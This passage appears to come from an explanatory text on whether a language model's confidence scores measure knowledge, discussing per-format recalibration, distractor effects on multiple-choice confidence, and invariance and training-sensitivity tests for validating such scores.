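Recalibration can't support a claim such as "the model is surer of its knowledge when it sees options". If the researcher recalibrates each format separately, average confidence in each format equals accuracy in that format, here 0.70 and 0.35. That difference would appear even if the original score had been the same for every answer. The raw averages can't support the claim on their own either, because a format can change how a model uses the percentage scale without changing its knowledge.

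Two scores can also be perfectly calibrated and still measure different things. When the wrong options are novelists, the score with options predicts whether the model can answer by elimination, and the score without options predicts whether it can recall the answer. Both are useful for deciding which answers to check, but only the score without options gives much evidence about whether the model knows who won the award.

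A claim that a score measures knowledge therefore needs evidence that the score stays about the same when only other things change, and that it changes when knowledge does. Replacing the distractors doesn't change what the model knows about the award, so a score that measures this knowledge should stay about the same. Training the model on the fact that Sugeno won should raise its confidence in his name in both formats, and by more than training it on an unrelated fact. If a score passes both tests, ranks questions in the same order across formats after correction for noise, and shows little DIF under several ways of matching, the remaining explanations are much harder to separate from knowledge. A score that fails these tests can still detect wrong answers well in the format where it was calibrated.
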